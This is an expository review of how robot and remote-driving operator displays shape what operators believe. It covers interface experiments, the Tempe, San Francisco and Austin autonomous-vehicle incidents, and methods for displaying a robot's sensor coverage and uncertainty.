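Drury and two colleagues compared two interfaces by having eight experienced rescue workers search a test arena for victims. Each worker used two robots, with 25 minutes per robot. One interface centred on a 3D map, with the video on a panel that turned with the camera, much as in Nielsen and colleagues' design. The other had a large video picture in the middle and a small map at the edge. Coloured boxes below the video turned yellow when the range sensors detected something about a foot away, and red at less than half a foot.

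The participants said what they were thinking as they worked. The researchers sorted 192 comments by whether they showed good or poor awareness of five things. These are the percentages of all comments made with each interface:

| Awareness of | Map interface: good / poor | Video interface: good / poor |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's location | 15.0 / 18.0 | 14.1 / 14.1 |
| What the robot was doing | 6.0 / 3.0 | 15.2 / 1.1 |
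| Obstacles around it | 12.0 / 21.0 | 29.3 / 23.9 |
| Its condition and driving mode | 2.0 / 6.0 | 1.1 / 9.8 |
| Progress of the search | 0 / 3.0 | 0 / 3.2 |

Drury and colleagues conclude that the map interface gave operators better awareness of the robot's location and condition, and that the video interface gave them better awareness of its activities and surroundings. Only the difference for activities was statistically significant. The map's reported advantage for condition is based on two good comments, compared with one for video, and a few fewer poor ones. For location, the map interface had slightly more good comments but also more poor ones.

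The video interface's advantage came partly from its robot, which had lights for dark areas and a second camera facing backwards, while the other robot had neither. On the map interface, blue blocks representing obstacles often covered the video, and turning the camera skewed the picture so much that people tilted their heads. The combination of map and video that had worked well in the corridors Nielsen and colleagues used was therefore awkward in a dark, cluttered arena.

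The participants' comments show how they understood the robot's behaviour, which times and collision counts could not. One participant said, "C'mon, I know I can fit through that hole," without realising that the robot was in a mode that stopped it near obstacles. Some people stopped trusting the blue blocks after seeing the robot drive through a few of them. With the video interface, people who watched the range sensor boxes turn red usually understood when the robot was about to stop itself. The boxes were a simple readout, but they showed the information that triggered the stop.

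### Watching a road and driving on it

Results from recent experiments with road vehicles seem to conflict on whether a view from above helps. *Bird's Eye View Effect on Situational Awareness in Remote Driving* (Boker and Lanir, 2023) compared an ordinary front view with two displays that added a top-down view. The addition did not improve people's situation awareness, and in some cases it made important features of the scene harder to perceive. Boker and Lanir returned to the question in *Don't Let the Pigeon Drive the Bus!* (2026), presented at CHI, a major conference on human-computer interaction.

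Kuczma and colleagues, who worked with a full-sized vehicle in Poznań, set out to challenge the 2023 result. They describe it as coming from 150 people recruited online, who did not control a vehicle. Their own 18 participants, mostly students with little or no experience of remote driving, drove a car-sized electric vehicle around a course 40 metres long in a car park. The course included a parking space, a tight turn, a chicane and a stop line. Each person drove it once with each of three displays, all of which drew the vehicle's predicted path:

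- a front camera picture with side cameras next to it
- a laser point cloud, seen from seven metres above the vehicle and tilted 30 degrees downwards
- a front camera picture with a separate laser view from straight above.

| Display | Usability (0–100) | Workload (0–100) | Lap time | Collisions | Distance from stop line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 64.7 | 42.7 | 149 s | 1.5 | 45 cm |
| Tilted laser view | 51.1 | 48.0 | 168 s | 1.9 | 28 cm |
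| Front camera and top-down laser view | 77.9 | 34.6 | 144 s | 1.6 | 27 cm |

People rated the display with both a camera and a top-down view as the most usable. It was also significantly faster and less demanding than the tilted laser view, but its only significant advantage over the cameras was the usability rating. Kuczma and colleagues write that it "maximizes safety margins", but none of the differences in collisions was significant, and people using the cameras had the fewest. Before comparing the displays, the researchers removed about 7% of the measurements as outliers, which may have included some of the worst driving.

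The two results conflict less than they appear to. Boker and Lanir measured what people noticed. Kuczma and colleagues did not test this, but measured how well people drove and what they thought of the display. Someone steering between cones mostly needs to judge distances, and a top-down view shows these without distortion. The driver also sees the gap change after each movement of the controls, so small misjudgements are easy to correct. Someone watching a street has to recognise people and objects, which look unfamiliar from above. The car park had cones and parked vehicles but no traffic, so it hardly tested this recognition.

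Neither experiment tested the view from above on its own. In Poznań, the laser-only display was tilted and the top-down one came with a front camera. The closest comparison there is between the display with side cameras and the one that replaced them with a top-down laser view. People clearly preferred the top-down view, but with only 18 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on their driving. Boker and Lanir also added the top-down view to a front view, so they found only that adding a second view did not help people notice more.

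Other extra views have also had mixed results. Mutzenich (2022) found that people had worse situation awareness of remote driving scenes when they were also shown a rear view. But the rescue workers had fewer collisions behind the robot that had a rear camera. An extra view takes attention away from the main one, so it helps most when the operator needs it for a specific task, such as reversing.

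### A left turn in fog

A remote assistant's job falls between watching and driving. *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance, situation awareness*, a 2026 study by Schrank, Kaas and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, tested 37 people on one such task. A simulated automated shuttle had stopped at a busy crossroads where the traffic signal had failed. The participant watched the oncoming cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and pressed a button when it seemed safe for the shuttle to turn left. The shuttle then made the turn itself.

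Each person did this 24 times. The researchers varied the camera position between the driver's view, a view from above and behind, and a view from straight above. Half of the trials had fog, and half had 3D boxes drawn around the road users that mattered for the turn. In a real vehicle, software would draw these boxes from sensor data.

Camera position had no significant overall effect on collisions, situation awareness, workload or usability. The boxes had a large effect in fog:

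| In fog, all camera positions | Without boxes | With boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Distance to nearest oncoming vehicle | 18.8 m | 26.3 m |
| Self-rated situation awareness (−14 to 46) | 10.6 | 23.9 |
| Mental demand (1–21) | 17.6 | 12.5 |

The collision rate could exceed 1, so it isn't the share of trials with a collision. In fog, the rate with boxes was the same as the average in clear weather. People took an average of 28.3 seconds to decide with boxes and 23.5 seconds without them. Schrank and colleagues suggest that people were being more careful with boxes, though reading the boxes may also have taken time.

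Without boxes, the camera position mattered in fog. The reported collision rates were 0.23 for the view from straight above, 0.36 for the driver's view and 0.65 for the view from above and behind. With boxes, all three fell to 0.12.

It is unclear which of the two raised cameras did so badly, because the paper labels them inconsistently. Its list of camera positions uses "third-person", normally the term for a view from behind, for a camera 30 metres up and pointing straight down. The discussion warns against the bird's-eye view, but the results table gives that view the lowest collision rate in fog. The camera 30 metres up is more likely to have failed, because the fog limited visibility to 25 metres. If the labels in the results are swapped, the view from straight above was the worst in fog.

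The boxes help regardless of these labels, but they have to be accurate, and the researchers did not vary their accuracy. In thick fog, an operator may see a cyclist only as a box, so if the vehicle's software misses the cyclist, the operator probably will too. The boxes could then make the operator more confident just when the operator can no longer check the vehicle independently.

### The case against realism

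Smallman and St. John (2005) argue in *Naive Realism* that a more realistic picture is frequently no easier to understand, though designers often assume it is. The brain samples only part of a scene and fills in the rest using assumptions that can be wrong. But because seeing feels easy, accurate and complete, people expect to take in a lifelike scene without effort.

When an object moves to twice the distance from a camera, its width on the screen halves, but the on-screen length of a stretch of ground running away from the camera shrinks to roughly a quarter. Smallman and St. John found that people judging distance tend to assume that both shrink at the slower rate. Someone who makes this mistake would judge a one-metre stretch of ground at the greater distance to be about half a metre long. Within arm's reach the error is too small to notice, so everyday experience does little to correct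 it.

In tests of displays for the US Navy, users preferred small, realistic 3D pictures of ships and aircraft to abstract military symbols and expected to do better with them, but they identified the symbols more reliably. Many aircraft look alike, and a realistic picture shows an aircraft's heading and pitch in the same outline, so an aircraft flying level to the south-east can look much like one heading east and descending.

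Smallman and St. John found a similar gap between preference and performance when people had to spot changes on a busy screen after an interruption. Many participants expected an instant replay to help, but they did worse with it than with no tool because they missed new changes while watching old ones. A plain table listing the important changes cut response times by as much as 80% and eliminated misses.

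They recommend simplifying a scene to the features that matter, warning people about errors they are likely to make, and unobtrusively adding information they are likely to miss. They accept that realism is sometimes useful. Firefighters, for instance, need to train with smoke, heat and noise. Users may also want a realistic picture because they worry that designers will remove something important.

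The argument applies to robot displays only in part. Nielsen and colleagues' combined display was a 3D perspective view, yet people drove much better with it than with a flat map. Steering down a corridor depends more on direction and rough clearance than on exact distances, and with the combined display people also didn't have to rotate the map in their heads. But the map in that display was not very realistic. It consisted of plain raised walls, close to the simplification Smallman and St. John recommend.

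Later work on driving scenes gives the argument some support. *How different levels of semantic segmentation affect human perception of driving scenes* reports two studies of views in which software coloured only certain types of object. People's hazard perception and situation awareness were usually as good as with a realistic view, and sometimes better.

Smallman and St. John's findings are also a reason for caution about the Poznań usability ratings, since people can prefer a display without performing better with it. The preference in the Poznań ratings had little to do with realism, though, because a laser point cloud looks less like a street than a camera picture does.

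### Knowledge of the robot's own perception

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers measured how well people did the task or how they felt about it. Nielsen and colleagues recorded times, collisions and workload. Kuczma and colleagues added usability ratings. Schrank and colleagues used a questionnaire in which people rated their own situation awareness, whereas SAGAT checks people's answers against the facts. None of the three teams asked operators what the robot had detected and compared the answers with the robot's data.

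The joystick vibrations in Idaho and the rescue workers' comments come closest, because they could reveal that a robot was responding to something its operator hadn't taken into account. They couldn't show when an operator expected a robot to respond to something it can't detect, such as a robotic mower steering around apples.

Nielsen and colleagues' display could easily produce that mistake. The robot's laser scanned only a few inches above the floor, so it would detect the legs of a table but not the top. An operator would see the whole table in the video panel, surrounded by a map that looked complete. The operator could drive quickly and safely through every experiment while believing that the robot could detect tabletops, because none of the tasks depended on whether it could.

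Researchers could test this by placing such a table on the route, stopping the task and asking the operator whether the robot has detected the top. In the fog experiment, they would instead need to ask what it means when no box appears. One operator might think the road is clear, and another that the shuttle can't detect anything there. In the simulation, both might wait for the same gap and get the same score. On a real road with an undetected cyclist, the first operator would be more likely to press the button.

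## How operators misread robots, and three road cases

Few displays let operators check what the robot has detected, so an operator who is wrong about this may not find out until the robot does something unexpected.

### Routes to error

The easiest mistake is to assume that the robot has detected whatever the operator can see. People make the same assumption about each other, and it usually works because human eyes are much alike. Suppose a delivery robot with a laser scanner approaches a clean glass door. The operator sees the frame, the handle and a "pull" sticker in the camera image. Most of the laser light passes through the glass, so the occupancy grid records free space where the door is. The operator expects the robot to stop, but it drives into the door. Experiments have found that people make similar mistakes about how far to the side a robot can see.

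Operators also misjudge which mode a robot is in. The mode determines what can make the robot stop and who has to notice a hazard. For instance, a remote assistant who has marked an area as drivable may forget that the vehicle's collision avoidance is no longer reliable there, and check the picture less carefully. The vehicle looks the same from outside in either mode.

Old data misleads operators most when one important detail changes quickly and the rest of the scene doesn't. A stopped school bus looks almost the same just before its red lights come on as just after. An operator looking at the earlier image could, in good faith, give a wrong answer about the lights. An operator who switches between several robots may also rely on an old memory, and think an aisle is clear because it was clear a minute ago.

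A display can mislead operators by drawing weak and strong detections alike. It can also create false confidence when its panels agree. If the 3D scene shows no cyclist, the planned path runs straight ahead and the status panel lists no errors, the operator seems to have three independent reasons to think the road is clear. But all three may depend on one detector that missed the cyclist.

A narrow question can mislead the person who answers it. Suppose a car prompts an agent to say whether a parked van is blocking its lane, and the correct answer is no. Someone who had watched the previous half-minute might know that a child had just run behind the van, but the form has no space to report it. An agent who joins when the question arrives doesn't know about the child and may not know what the car will do after each answer.

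To blame a display for an accident, an investigator has to show that the display led someone to a wrong belief and that the belief changed what happened. The crashes in Tempe and San Francisco and the school bus incident in Austin each meet part of that test.

### Tempe, March 2018

The woman whom Uber's test car killed in Tempe, Elaine Herzberg, was crossing a wide road with her bicycle at night, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB's final report, from 2019, reconstructs what the software registered:

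| Time before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8–2.7 s | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
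| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the label changed, the software stopped using Herzberg's earlier positions to predict her path, so it kept treating her as a newly detected object even though she was crossing steadily. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had identified a dangerous situation. It then held back braking for one second, because Uber had added a delay to prevent hard braking after false detections. The car travelled about 19 metres in that second. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

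The safety driver could have seen Herzberg through the windscreen, but she was looking down. The NTSB found that she had been streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked up about a second before impact. The agency named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight of its safety drivers as a contributing factor.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A rough calculation supports this. At 44 miles per hour (19.7 metres per second), a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 57 metres to stop. The car covered that distance in 2.9 seconds.

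Even an attentive driver could have assumed that the car had recognised Herzberg too, and waited to see whether it would brake. Waiting two seconds would have used up most of that time, and nothing warned the driver that the car's predictions were failing.

The Tempe crash is weak evidence about misreading a display, because the driver was looking at neither the road nor the car's screen. It is better evidence against a design that relies on a person as a backup but doesn't tell them when the software is performing poorly. An alarm for repeated changes in the software's label for an object close to the car's path would have been more useful than an alarm for every label change, which drivers would have learned to ignore because labels often change harmlessly.

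The investigation also shows why early findings should be treated with caution. The NTSB said in its preliminary report that the system was not designed to alert the driver, then corrected this in its final report, which identified the late alarm.

### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over, dragging her about six metres and seriously injuring her.

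The most detailed public account comes from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to investigate. They found that the software mistook the impact for a collision with the side of the car, so it tried to leave the traffic lane. The woman's legs remained visible to a camera on the left side, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

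Remote staff did not decide to pull the car over. The engineer Phil Koopman points out in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that the car did not wait for instructions, so the staff had no chance to intervene.

About three minutes after the crash, the car sent Cruise a 14-second video that showed the collision but ended before the dragging. Contractors who reached the scene within an hour saw marks on the road indicating that the car had moved with the woman underneath. In the early hours of the next morning, staff had access to a longer recording that showed the dragging. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators later that day, so the company's failure to explain it clearly to the regulators was a problem of disclosure rather than of what a display showed.

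Every frame of the short video was accurate, but a viewer that evening would reasonably have concluded that the car hit the woman and stopped. That mistake could not have caused the dragging, which had already ended, but it could have delayed a decision to take other cars off the road.

Koopman imagines a different version in which the car waits and a remote operator in Arizona tells it to pull over. A 3D scene drawn from tracked objects would probably have shown an empty space where the woman was, because the software was not tracking her. The side camera would have shown her legs. The operator would have had to look at the camera view, understand what it showed and realise that the software had missed her.

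### Austin, January 2026

In Austin, the car did send a request for help. The available official account is the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, dated 3 March 2026.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were extended on the driver's side. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry. An empty Waymo car in the left eastbound lane was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and Texas law required it to stay stopped.

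Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car passed the bus in the right eastbound lane, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

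The car's software had enough information to stop the car and send a question about a school bus, but the NTSB does not give the software's labels or probabilities. The NTSB also does not describe what was on the agent's screen. The agent may have used all the camera views and the 3D scene that Waymo describes, or only glanced at one picture.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office on remote assistance at seven companies, raises the possibility that a delayed picture could explain the agent's answer. But Waymo's typical delay is only a fraction of a second. The picture would have to date from before the bus's signals came on, so the connection would probably have had to stall for much longer than usual. Markey's office also asks whether the agent held a US driving licence. The agent probably did, since the Waymo staff with only foreign licences work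 overseas.

The wording of the question is another possible cause. It asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so an agent who recognised the bus but failed to see the lights would answer "No", as would one who took it for an ordinary bus. Separate questions would at least have shown which mistake the agent made.

The traffic may have made the mistake easier to make. Cars in the westbound lane beside the bus passed between it and the Waymo car and could have briefly blocked the view. Four drivers had also gone past before the agent replied, which may have made it look as though the bus was not loading. An agent who had just been assigned the request might not have known that the Waymo car had stopped first and that the other drivers were breaking the law.

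Agents also work quickly. An exchange usually lasts seconds before the agent becomes available for another car, Waymo says in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). Waymo judges agents on correctness and handling time, and withdraws their certification immediately after a mistake. These incentives could encourage care, speed or both, and the preliminary findings don't show how they affected this answer.

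### The wider school bus problem

Most of what investigators have published about Waymo and school buses concerns a different failure. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an evaluation in October 2025 after a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and past its extended stop arm while students were getting off.

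Waymo explained such incidents in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are programmed not to block priority vehicles, including school buses. Software that Waymo deployed widely in mid-September changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After this change, some cars stopped for a school bus, calculated that they might be in its way, and moved off while its signals were still on.

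An operator with an accurate display could still have failed to foresee this. The display could have labelled the bus correctly and shown the lights in the right colour, because the error was in the software's conclusion that the car should move. To foresee it, the operator would have needed to know that the software had begun to treat the stopped car as an obstruction.

Waymo changed the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. On 12 January, the car initially stopped and stayed stopped. If the agent's answer caused it to leave, a human check meant to make the car safer reversed its correct decision to stay stopped.

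Later developments have not settled whether that happened or explained the agent's answer. Local station Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the NTSB added a 25 March incident, in which a Waymo vehicle passed a bus, to its investigation. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the known violations came after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months and warned against guessing its conclusions.

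For now, Austin is the closest match among the three cases. An agent gave a wrong answer about the scene, and the car then did what the answer implied was safe. But the display's part in the mistake is unknown. The agent might have had a poor picture, or a clear one and too little time to study it.

### Can the car reject bad advice?

Waymo maintains that its software, never the remote agent, is in control. It wrote the letter to Markey after the Austin incident but before the NTSB published its findings. In the letter, Waymo describes an agent's input as "a piece of data or advice" that the software can use or reject, and adds that the car often resolves a question before an agent answers. Waymo says it checks with every software release that its cars refuse unsafe paths.

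A video that Waymo points to provides some evidence for this. In it, an agent suggested a route, and the car delayed taking it because a cyclist was about to enter its path. The car could check the suggestion because its sensors had detected the cyclist and its software could compare the cyclist's predicted position with the route.

A fact is harder for the software to check than a path, particularly when the car has requested that fact, because the software would have little need to request it if it already had conclusive evidence that the bus's signals were active. Waymo says its cars sometimes request help even when they could confidently proceed, but the answer still matters most when the software is uncertain.

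In its own letter to Markey, the robotaxi company Zoox similarly promises that the car would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality", even if an agent's information is out of date. But the software can only check guidance against what its sensors registered and how it interpreted that data. If it has misread the bus's lights, a wrong answer from the agent may appear to confirm the mistake.

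A small calculation shows how a car could retain the power to reject an answer and still accept a wrong one. Suppose the software assigns a probability p to the signals being active. An agent answers "No", and the software assumes that agents give the correct answer a share r of the time, whether or not the signals are active. The new probability is:

p_new = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r)

An occupancy grid combines evidence using this same rule, but with log-odds instead of probabilities. The rule is only an illustration here, because Waymo has not published how its software weighs an answer.

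| Probability before the answer | After "No", if agents are right 99% of the time | After "No", if agents are right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.015 | 0.14 |
| 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.68 |

If the car may proceed only when the probability is below 0.05, it would drive on in just one of these four cases, the one that combines an uncertain starting estimate with the assumption that agents are almost always right. An average accuracy of 99% could justify that assumption for most questions but not for the hardest ones, where cars need the most help and agents may make more mistakes. The agent and the software may also be relying on the same blocked camera view. Their errors would then not be independent, and the formula would give the agent's answer too much weight.

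Critics see Austin as a counterexample to Waymo's claim. Markey's office argues that the incident "casts doubt" on the companies' assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, quotes the claim that the computer rejects bad advice and replies, "Apparently not for school buses". He says a remote assistant triggered the incident.

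A similar case had happened earlier. Koopman writes in his article on remote assistants that a Waymo car went through a red light in January 2024 after an incorrect remote input. Here too, the car needed information about the state of a signal.

Koopman had criticised the broader claim about control before the NTSB published its findings. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that being in charge of driving is different from performing all of it. Waymo had described an agent's answer as just one additional input. Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to a modern car's computer, yet nobody concludes that the person pressing it isn't driving. The comparison somewhat overstates the agent's role, because a pedal acts continuously and the Austin agent sent only one word. But that word addressed the decision that mattered, whether the car had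 to remain stopped.

The critics claim slightly more than the published evidence supports. The NTSB establishes that the car moved after the agent replied, but not that it would have stayed stopped without the reply. Earlier cars had stopped for school buses and then moved off because of their own software, and the inquiry into the recall has not settled whether Waymo had fully fixed that fault. If the fault recurred on 12 January, the car might have moved even without the agent's wrong answer.

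Waymo's claim also covers two kinds of control, and the Austin case is evidence against only one of them. The software did steer the car, and it might have braked for a child in the road whatever the agent had said. Waymo argues similarly in the recall filing that the cars' systems for detecting people remained fully functional as they passed buses. But the law requires drivers to wait because a child can appear from in front of a bus with very little warning, and a car that passes the bus and relies on braking in time gives up that protection.

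Waymo logs every exchange between an agent and a car, so it should be able to determine the software's estimate before and after the agent's answer, which pictures the agent opened and for how long. It could also count how often cars reject agents' factual answers. Waymo declined to give Markey's office detailed figures on remote assistance, calling them confidential business information. Outsiders know that the software can reject an agent's answer, but without a count of rejections they can't tell whether it does so often enough to protect against a mistaken agent.

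## Showing what the robot can sense and how sure it is

An operator who sees a table in a robot's camera picture usually can't tell from the display that the robot's laser detects only the table's legs. Designers have tried several ways to show what a robot's sensors detect, and some of their displays also show how certain the robot's software is.

### Readings arranged by direction

One early design, the sensory egosphere, arranges readings by the direction they came from instead of by their place on a map. Roboticists at Vanderbilt University developed it around 2000 from an idea by the engineer James Albus. It resembles a glass ball with the robot at its centre. When a sensor registers something, the software stores the reading and the time near the point on the ball that lies in that direction. The operator can then see what the different sensors have registered in each direction.

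For an object x metres ahead of the robot, y metres to its left and z metres above its sensors, two angles fix the point on the ball:

angle to the left = atan2(y, x)

angle upwards = atan2(z, √(x² + y²))

A running drill two metres ahead of the robot, two metres to its left and one metre up appears on the ball 45 degrees to the left and 19 degrees up. A pair of microphones may give the drill's direction but not its distance. The direction is enough to place the sound on the ball, but placing it on a floor plan would also require the distance.

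The ball, by contrast, leaves out distance, so a cup half a metre away and a lorry fifty metres away can appear in the same spot. Its readings also go out of date as the robot moves. If the robot drives one metre forward, the drill will be 63 degrees to the left, while the direction of a siren ten times as far away will have shifted by only 1.5 degrees. To update an old reading, the software needs the distance to the source, which the microphones may not have measured.

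An empty patch on the ball is also ambiguous, because the sensors may have found nothing in that direction or no sensor may point that way.

### Coverage, readings and interpretation

Walker, Phung and colleagues (2022), in *Virtual, Augmented, and Mixed Reality for Human-Robot Interaction*, surveyed 175 papers and sorted the displays in them by what they draw. Many use augmented reality (AR), which adds computer graphics to a person's view of their real surroundings. The survey has separate categories for where a sensor collects data, what it has measured, and which regions the software has identified from the measurements. For a robot with a laser a few inches above the floor, facing a table, these would look quite different:

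| What the display draws | Source of the data | What appears at the table |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The sensor's position, angle and range | A thin flat sheet just above the floor |
| Readings | The latest measurements | A few dots on each leg |
| Interpreted region | Software that analyses the measurements | Drivable floor between the legs |

Only the coverage display would show the operator that the laser can't detect the tabletop. The drivable region is the best guide to what the robot will do next, and the robot may drive between the table's legs and hit the top.

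The survey also lists regions that don't depend on current sensing. Some show how far the robot can reach (part of its Wirkwelt, in Uexküll's terms), and others are areas a person has drawn, such as a keep-out zone. If a display colours all these regions on the same floor, the operator needs a way to tell them apart.

Walker and colleagues say, for example, that a planned path bending around a wall indicates that the robot sees the wall. That inference is safe only if the planner relies on live readings. A planner using a stored map would bend the path in the same place even if the laser had failed.

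Coverage displays can overstate what a robot senses, because a sensor's specifications describe ideal conditions. A circle drawn at the laser's full range would include the floor behind a crate, which the laser can't reach, and a glass door, which it may not detect. Software can trim the circle where the laser hits something, which removes the floor behind the crate but doesn't help with glass the laser fails to detect.

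### Marking a robot's field of view

People can see across more than 180 degrees, but the humanoid robot Pepper has a horizontal field of view of only 54.4 degrees. At a distance of one metre, its camera covers a strip about 1.03 metres wide. Pepper's large, forward-facing eyes do not suggest such a narrow view. In an earlier experiment, people assumed that a robot could see a cup well outside its field of view and expected it to pass them the cup.

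In *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality*, Wang, Phatak and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of marking the Pepper robot's field of view. Their 41 participants wore an AR headset and sat about 3.3 metres from the robot, which had a table of tools and parts in front of it. They needed four objects from the table to assemble a model aeroplane. For each one, they asked Pepper to hand it over if they thought the robot could see it, and otherwise said they would get it themselves. The experimenters never told them whether they were right.

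The indicators ranged from the robot's face to the table:

- deeper eye sockets, whose edges blocked the view at the same angle as the camera's limit
- small blocks beside the eyes
- long panels running from the sides of the eyes to the table
- blocks standing on the table at the edges of the camera's view.

Everyone tried the robot without an indicator, with the eye sockets, and with the small blocks, in varying order. They then tried either the panels or the table blocks.

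| Indicator | Correct guesses | Mean confidence (1–7) | Mean time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 5.7 | 9.6 s |
| Deeper eye sockets | 85% | 5.6 | 11.0 s |
| Blocks beside the eyes | 71% | 5.3 | 9.5 s |
| Panels from eyes to table | 81% | 6.2 | 6.6 s |
| Blocks on the table | 95% | 5.9 | 11.4 s |

Each person made one guess per indicator, so the 95% is 19 of 20 people and the 81% is 17 of 21. With the small blocks beside the eyes, people made only two more correct guesses out of 41 than with no indicator. The statistical tests compared each result with random guessing, not with the robot without an indicator. People also always saw the table blocks and panels last, after thinking about the question several times. The table blocks' advantage over no indicator is large enough that practice is unlikely to explain all of it, but the ranking of the middle indicators is uncertain.

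Participants' confidence barely varied. Without an indicator, a third of them were wrong, yet average confidence was almost the same as with the table blocks. Operators' confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether they have correctly judged what a robot can see.

The panels were supposed to block off the areas outside the robot's view. The designers had not expected some people to read them in almost exactly the reverse way, as beams of vision coming from the robot's eyes. One participant thought the robot could see the red screwdriver because a "flare" lit it up. The headset made this mistake worse because it adds light to the wearer's view but can't block any, so the tools behind the panels remained visible and seemed to glow. Wang and colleagues warn that people who misread the panels may also be overconfident.

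The deeper eye sockets did surprisingly well, perhaps because people could imagine looking out of them. A manufacturer could build the sockets into the robot, so nobody would need a headset.

Unlike most tests of operator displays, this one compared people's beliefs about the robot with the facts, but those facts were geometric, such as whether an object was inside the camera's view. An object in view may still be hidden behind another object, or the software may fail to recognise it, and this kind of indicator would look the same in each case.

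### Colouring a road scene by category

Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel of a camera image to a category, such as road, car or pedestrian. A display can then draw each category in a single colour, so that the operator sees the outlines of the scene without its textures, shadows and lettering.

The two Haifa studies in *How different levels of semantic segmentation affect human perception of driving scenes* began with the problem that sending detailed video to a remote operator takes a lot of bandwidth and causes delay. An uncompressed colour image generally uses 24 bits per pixel, but labelling each pixel as one of 16 categories takes only four. This would shrink a full-HD picture from 6.2 million bytes to about one million, and large patches of a single colour also compress well.

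People usually understood scenes in which only some types of object were coloured as well as they understood realistic ones, so leaving out detail does not necessarily make a scene harder to understand. But the studies tested how well people perceived the road, and a remote operator also needs to know what the vehicle has missed. If the software labels a pedestrian's pixels as road, a fully segmented picture shows an empty road. A transparent layer of colour over the ordinary video would reveal the error by leaving the pedestrian visible but uncoloured, though it would need more bandwidth than the segmented picture alone.

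A coloured scene shows what the vehicle is acting on only if the planner uses the same categories. A control centre could run its own segmentation on the video, and an end-to-end policy may have no such categories. The colours could then be correct without influencing the vehicle's path, a weakness they would share with a decoder attached to a neural network.

### Drawing uncertainty

The simplest method is to shade each cell of an occupancy grid darker as the probability of an object rises, so that a thin table leg at 0.71 looks paler than a crate at 0.97. But shading alone can't distinguish conflicting evidence from missing evidence. With OctoMap's values, one laser hit and two misses leave a cell at 0.51, almost the same grey as a cell at 0.5 that no ray has reached. An operator might want to look more closely at the first cell, which could hold something thin or moving, and send the robot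 to a better viewpoint for the second. Hatching or a separate colour for unmeasured cells would show the difference.

For a robot's position, a designer might draw a circle around the icon. If the errors in the two directions are independent and each has a standard deviation of σ, the chance that the true position lies within k standard deviations is:

probability = 1 − e^(−k²/2)

A circle with a radius of two standard deviations therefore contains the robot 86% of the time, rather than the 95% that applies to a single measurement. If the standard deviation is 10 centimetres, a 95% circle needs a radius of about 24 centimetres. Either circle is correct, but an operator judging whether the robot will clear a doorway needs to know which one the display shows.

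A circle can't represent every kind of uncertainty about a robot's position. A common localisation program keeps hundreds of guesses about where the robot is and which way it faces. It compares the laser readings with those expected for each guess, drops the guesses that match poorly and copies those that match well. *Robot localization in a mapped environment using Adaptive Monte Carlo algorithm* (2025) shows these guesses in RViz as red arrows, which started widely scattered in a simulated maze and drew together as the robot took measurements. In a warehouse with two identical aisles, the arrows could form two clusters, showing both possible positions. An icon at their average position would put the robot inside the shelves between the aisles. A tight cluster shows only that the remaining guesses are similar, so it can still be in the wrong aisle.

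Predicted movement raises the same problem. Suppose software gives a pedestrian a 70% chance of staying on the kerb and a 30% chance of crossing. A single averaged path would run along the gutter, the least likely outcome. Two lines of different thickness would be more accurate, but with three possible paths for each of twelve road users, the display would need 36 lines. *Uncertain Pointer* (2026) proposes a similar approach for objects, in which a robot unsure of a target marks several candidate locations in AR.

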